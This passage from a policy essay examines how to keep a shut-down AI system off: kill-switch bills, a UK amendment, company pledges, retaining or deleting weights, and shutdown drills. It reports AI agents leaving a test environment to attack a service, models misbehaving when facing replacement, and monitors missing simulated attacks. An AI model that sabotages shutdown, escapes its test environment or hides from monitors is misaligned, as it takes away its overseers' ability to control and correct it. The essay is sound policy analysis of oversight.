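- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
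- it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

These conditions would probably not have covered Fable 5, because the bypass involved people misusing a model that had not escaped control. It is less clear whether they would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the attack occurred "during an internal evaluation". But the bill describes tests in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs.

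The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that excludes a model too new to have earned anything, including one that a company uses only internally. To cover such models, the department would need to change the definition, which it could do by rule.

Once the secretary orders a shutdown, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The system stays off in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. After that, the bill gives the company no way to show that it has fixed the fault. The bill would let the secretary keep a repaired model off indefinitely, or restart a faulty one because the company called.

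A company that ignored the order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from the system would take in more than it paid in fines. The attorney general could also take the company to court, which might be the stronger threat. In Europe, the maximum fine for defying the Commission is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum is about 11 days' revenue.

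The three Commerce Department proposals rely more on checking models before release. MONITOR would require government approval before an advanced model could be released. A company would presumably need approval again after a shutdown only if the shutdown cancelled the original approval. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator deciding on a restart would have fewer standards to judge the model by. Both proposals would leave the testing to independent organisations.

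SAFE AI goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast a model's abilities may grow. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the commerce secretary's power to halt models would begin almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, then for more than a year the secretary could halt models without any agreed standard for restarting them. Congress could avoid this by requiring every emergency order to state a condition for restarting.

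None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. In September, Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance.

### Britain's rejected kill switch

In June 2026 Sobel told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangered the public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would have let ministers shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

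Sobel's amendment has the clearest restart rule in the table. Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. But the rule covers the data centre, not the model, so a company could run the same model somewhere else. It also doesn't say who decides whether the preventive steps are good enough.

The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by*. It argued that a British block would do little if the same systems stayed available abroad, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is true of an attack from another country, but it is less convincing for a dangerous system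 running in a British data centre, which ministers could stop regardless of what other countries did.

In Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, calling it a "vital safety net", as quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In October the government proposed its own amendment, which would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI regulation. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

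### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once had a written condition for restarting a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the October 2024 version, if Anthropic couldn't make a released model safe enough, even with temporary measures, it would replace the model with a less capable one and restore the original only once the required safeguards were ready. If the company couldn't protect the model's weights from theft, it would delete them. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

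In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also turned some of its earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

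Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for a pause in developing new models, because rivals may gain the lead while it waits. It is weaker for a fault in one model. Withdrawing a model that deceives its users protects them even if competitors do nothing, as long as those users don't switch to something worse. The promise did little to bind Anthropic, because the company could remove it by publishing a new version of its own policy, and the main consequence was criticism.

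Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to get round the rules, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code covers the models' behaviour but sets no rules for when Microsoft should leave a model off, so a model that followed it perfectly would obey an order to restart as readily as an order to shut down. Microsoft could usefully add a rule that its models must not campaign for their own return or another model's.

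In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a legally required delay. Once a company had built a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, the president's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

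A fixed wait is easier to keep to than an open-ended shutdown because everyone knows when it will end, and nobody has to take the blame for ordering it. It also gives testers time before the company depends on the new model. But 90 days may not be enough to expose a rare fault, as Waymo found on the freeways. After the wait, the company can go ahead unless somebody intervenes, so a slow or understaffed regulator would allow everything.

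Axios reported that OpenAI staff must pause an agent when the company's monitoring system warns that the agent may be doing something dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the warning was a false alarm. The same principle would suit restarts after a serious fault, with the system staying off until somebody has shown that it is safe.

### Keeping the weights or deleting them

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and the company hoped they would have less reason to do so if retirement were less final. It also said that some users were attached to particular models, that researchers could still learn from old ones, and that the models might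 have interests that matter morally. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them.

Keeping a model costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which cost less than $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The systems covered by the AI Kill Switch Act would each take more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but a company that has kept the weights can bring such a model back for the cost of running it. This makes a mistaken shutdown easy to correct, but it also lets anyone pressing for a restart argue that it would be quick and cheap.

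Deletion removes that temptation, and regulators have sometimes required it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The resulting order barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

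But deleting a model also destroys evidence. Families suing OpenAI might want experts to test GPT-4o itself, and engineers studying an AI accident need the exact version that caused it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights and operating records of any system the government shut down. The EU's AI Act has a milder rule for high-risk systems. A company investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

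Deletion also rules out a justified return. Bendectin, the morning-sickness pill, could come back because its ingredients still existed. If a regulator shut down an AI model on a false suspicion and made its owner delete it, the owner would have to train a new one, which might behave differently. Deletion makes most sense when keeping the weights is itself dangerous, for example because criminals are likely to steal them. In most other cases, it is better to keep the weights and make them hard to use.

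One way to do that would be to encrypt the weights, destroy every unencrypted copy, and divide the key among the company, the regulator and a court so that any two of them could unlock the model together. Investigators could still study it, but the company couldn't restart it alone. The weakness is that nobody can prove there isn't another copy.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more ambitious plan, in which AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence. If the authorities let the licence lapse, the chips would stop, no matter who held the model's weights. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated tampering. Every country with access to advanced chips would also have to take part, since a banned model could otherwise run on unlicensed chips.

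### Newman's six recommendations

Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essay on shutting down a misbehaving AI ends with six recommendations for switching a system off in an emergency. Some are more useful than others for keeping it off.

**Independent authority.** Newman wants an independent group, probably a government body, to have the power to shut AI down. His model is the range safety officer, who decides whether to blow up a rocket that has gone off course. The officer has to withstand pressure only until the rocket is destroyed, but someone keeping an AI system off may have to withstand it for months. Experience with aircraft, medicines and reactors supports the recommendation, as does Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT. The vote on Vioxx and the June order against Anthropic show that an official body can still have conflicts of interest or act on thin evidence. A coalition that includes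 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

**Clear criteria.** Newman admits that it will be difficult to write unambiguous rules for when to shut a system down. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths is clear, but its definition of a loss of control includes disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which could cover anything from an attack on a power grid to an editing mistake in a hospital's records. Criteria for a restart have more support from practice. The FAA gave Boeing a list of required repairs, so Boeing knew what it had to do and the agency had a reason to withhold approval until the repairs were done.

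Companies can cut off access to a model quickly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two within an evening. Noticing that a system needs to be stopped is harder. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Shutting a system down quickly also does nothing to keep it off, although people may be more willing to shut one down if they know they can reverse a mistaken shutdown.

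Newman's advice to rehearse shutdowns rests mainly on argument and on the example of other industries. A drill can show whether staff know whom to call and which services stop working. Sobel's amendment would have required regular emergency exercises. Nobody seems to have tested whether such drills make an AI shutdown last longer. Drills that end after an hour probably won't, because the pressure to restart takes longer to build. A better drill would leave the system off for several days and let real customers complain.

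Newman also says that advanced AI should stay out of **critical systems**, since it might have to be shut down at any time. Good evidence supports this reasoning, because shutdowns have generally lasted longer where people had substitutes. Customers also can't count on compensation. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend its service if the law requires it and exclude liability for the consequences. But a total ban would lead to deaths if AI made hospitals safer, and the Pentagon's use of Claude suggests that important users would ignore it. NEPIC's advice includes the more practical option of testing a fallback, such as another supplier or a manual procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for the government to consider a similar requirement.

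His last recommendation, to avoid a **monoculture**, has the most complicated evidence. Variety reduces the pressure to restart any one system, as it probably did for Fable 5 and Cruise. But it doesn't help if the alternatives share the fault, and having more developers raises the chance that one of them will run something dangerous. Variety is most useful when the systems don't share faults and one authority can stop them all.

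Newman wasn't confident even in the full list. He thought that relying on a shutdown would still be an "extremely questionable safety plan".

### When officials misuse a shutdown

A government that can keep any AI model off could use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. Judge Lin's finding of probable retaliation against Anthropic suggests that this danger is real. Officials could also keep a harmless model off until its owner agreed to unrelated demands.

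NEPIC describes how the June order cut British users off from Anthropic's newest models without warning, and points out that an American official can do this just by sending a letter. Smith objects that Britain's October amendment would give ministers wide discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world after very little scrutiny in Parliament. More friction with regulators could also delay British access to new models, including ones that find security flaws.

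Misuse of shutdown orders would also make justified shutdowns harder to maintain. If people come to see the orders as political favours or punishments, they will be less likely to believe the next one is justified, and the companies affected will find it easier to win support for a restart.

Publishing the reasons for an order is the simplest protection. Sobel's amendment would have given ministers seven days to report to Parliament and required them to arrange a debate. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is sensible if the details would help attackers, but officials could still state the type of hazard and what the company must do about it.

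An expiry date would protect companies from an endless shutdown order, but it could also let a dangerous system restart just because time had run out. Lawmakers could avoid this by splitting the decision between an official and an independent body. The official could order an emergency shutdown for, say, 14 days, and the order would lapse unless the body examined the evidence and confirmed the hazard. If it did, the system would stay off until it met a published restart condition, and the company could ask the same body for a new decision whenever it had evidence of a repair.

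Compensation might also help. Sobel's amendment would have let the High Court award it to operators after some kinds of enforcement action. A company that expected payment for a mistaken shutdown would have less reason to fight for an immediate restart, and officials would have more reason to check their evidence first. But a minister with a tight budget might hesitate to stop a dangerous system.
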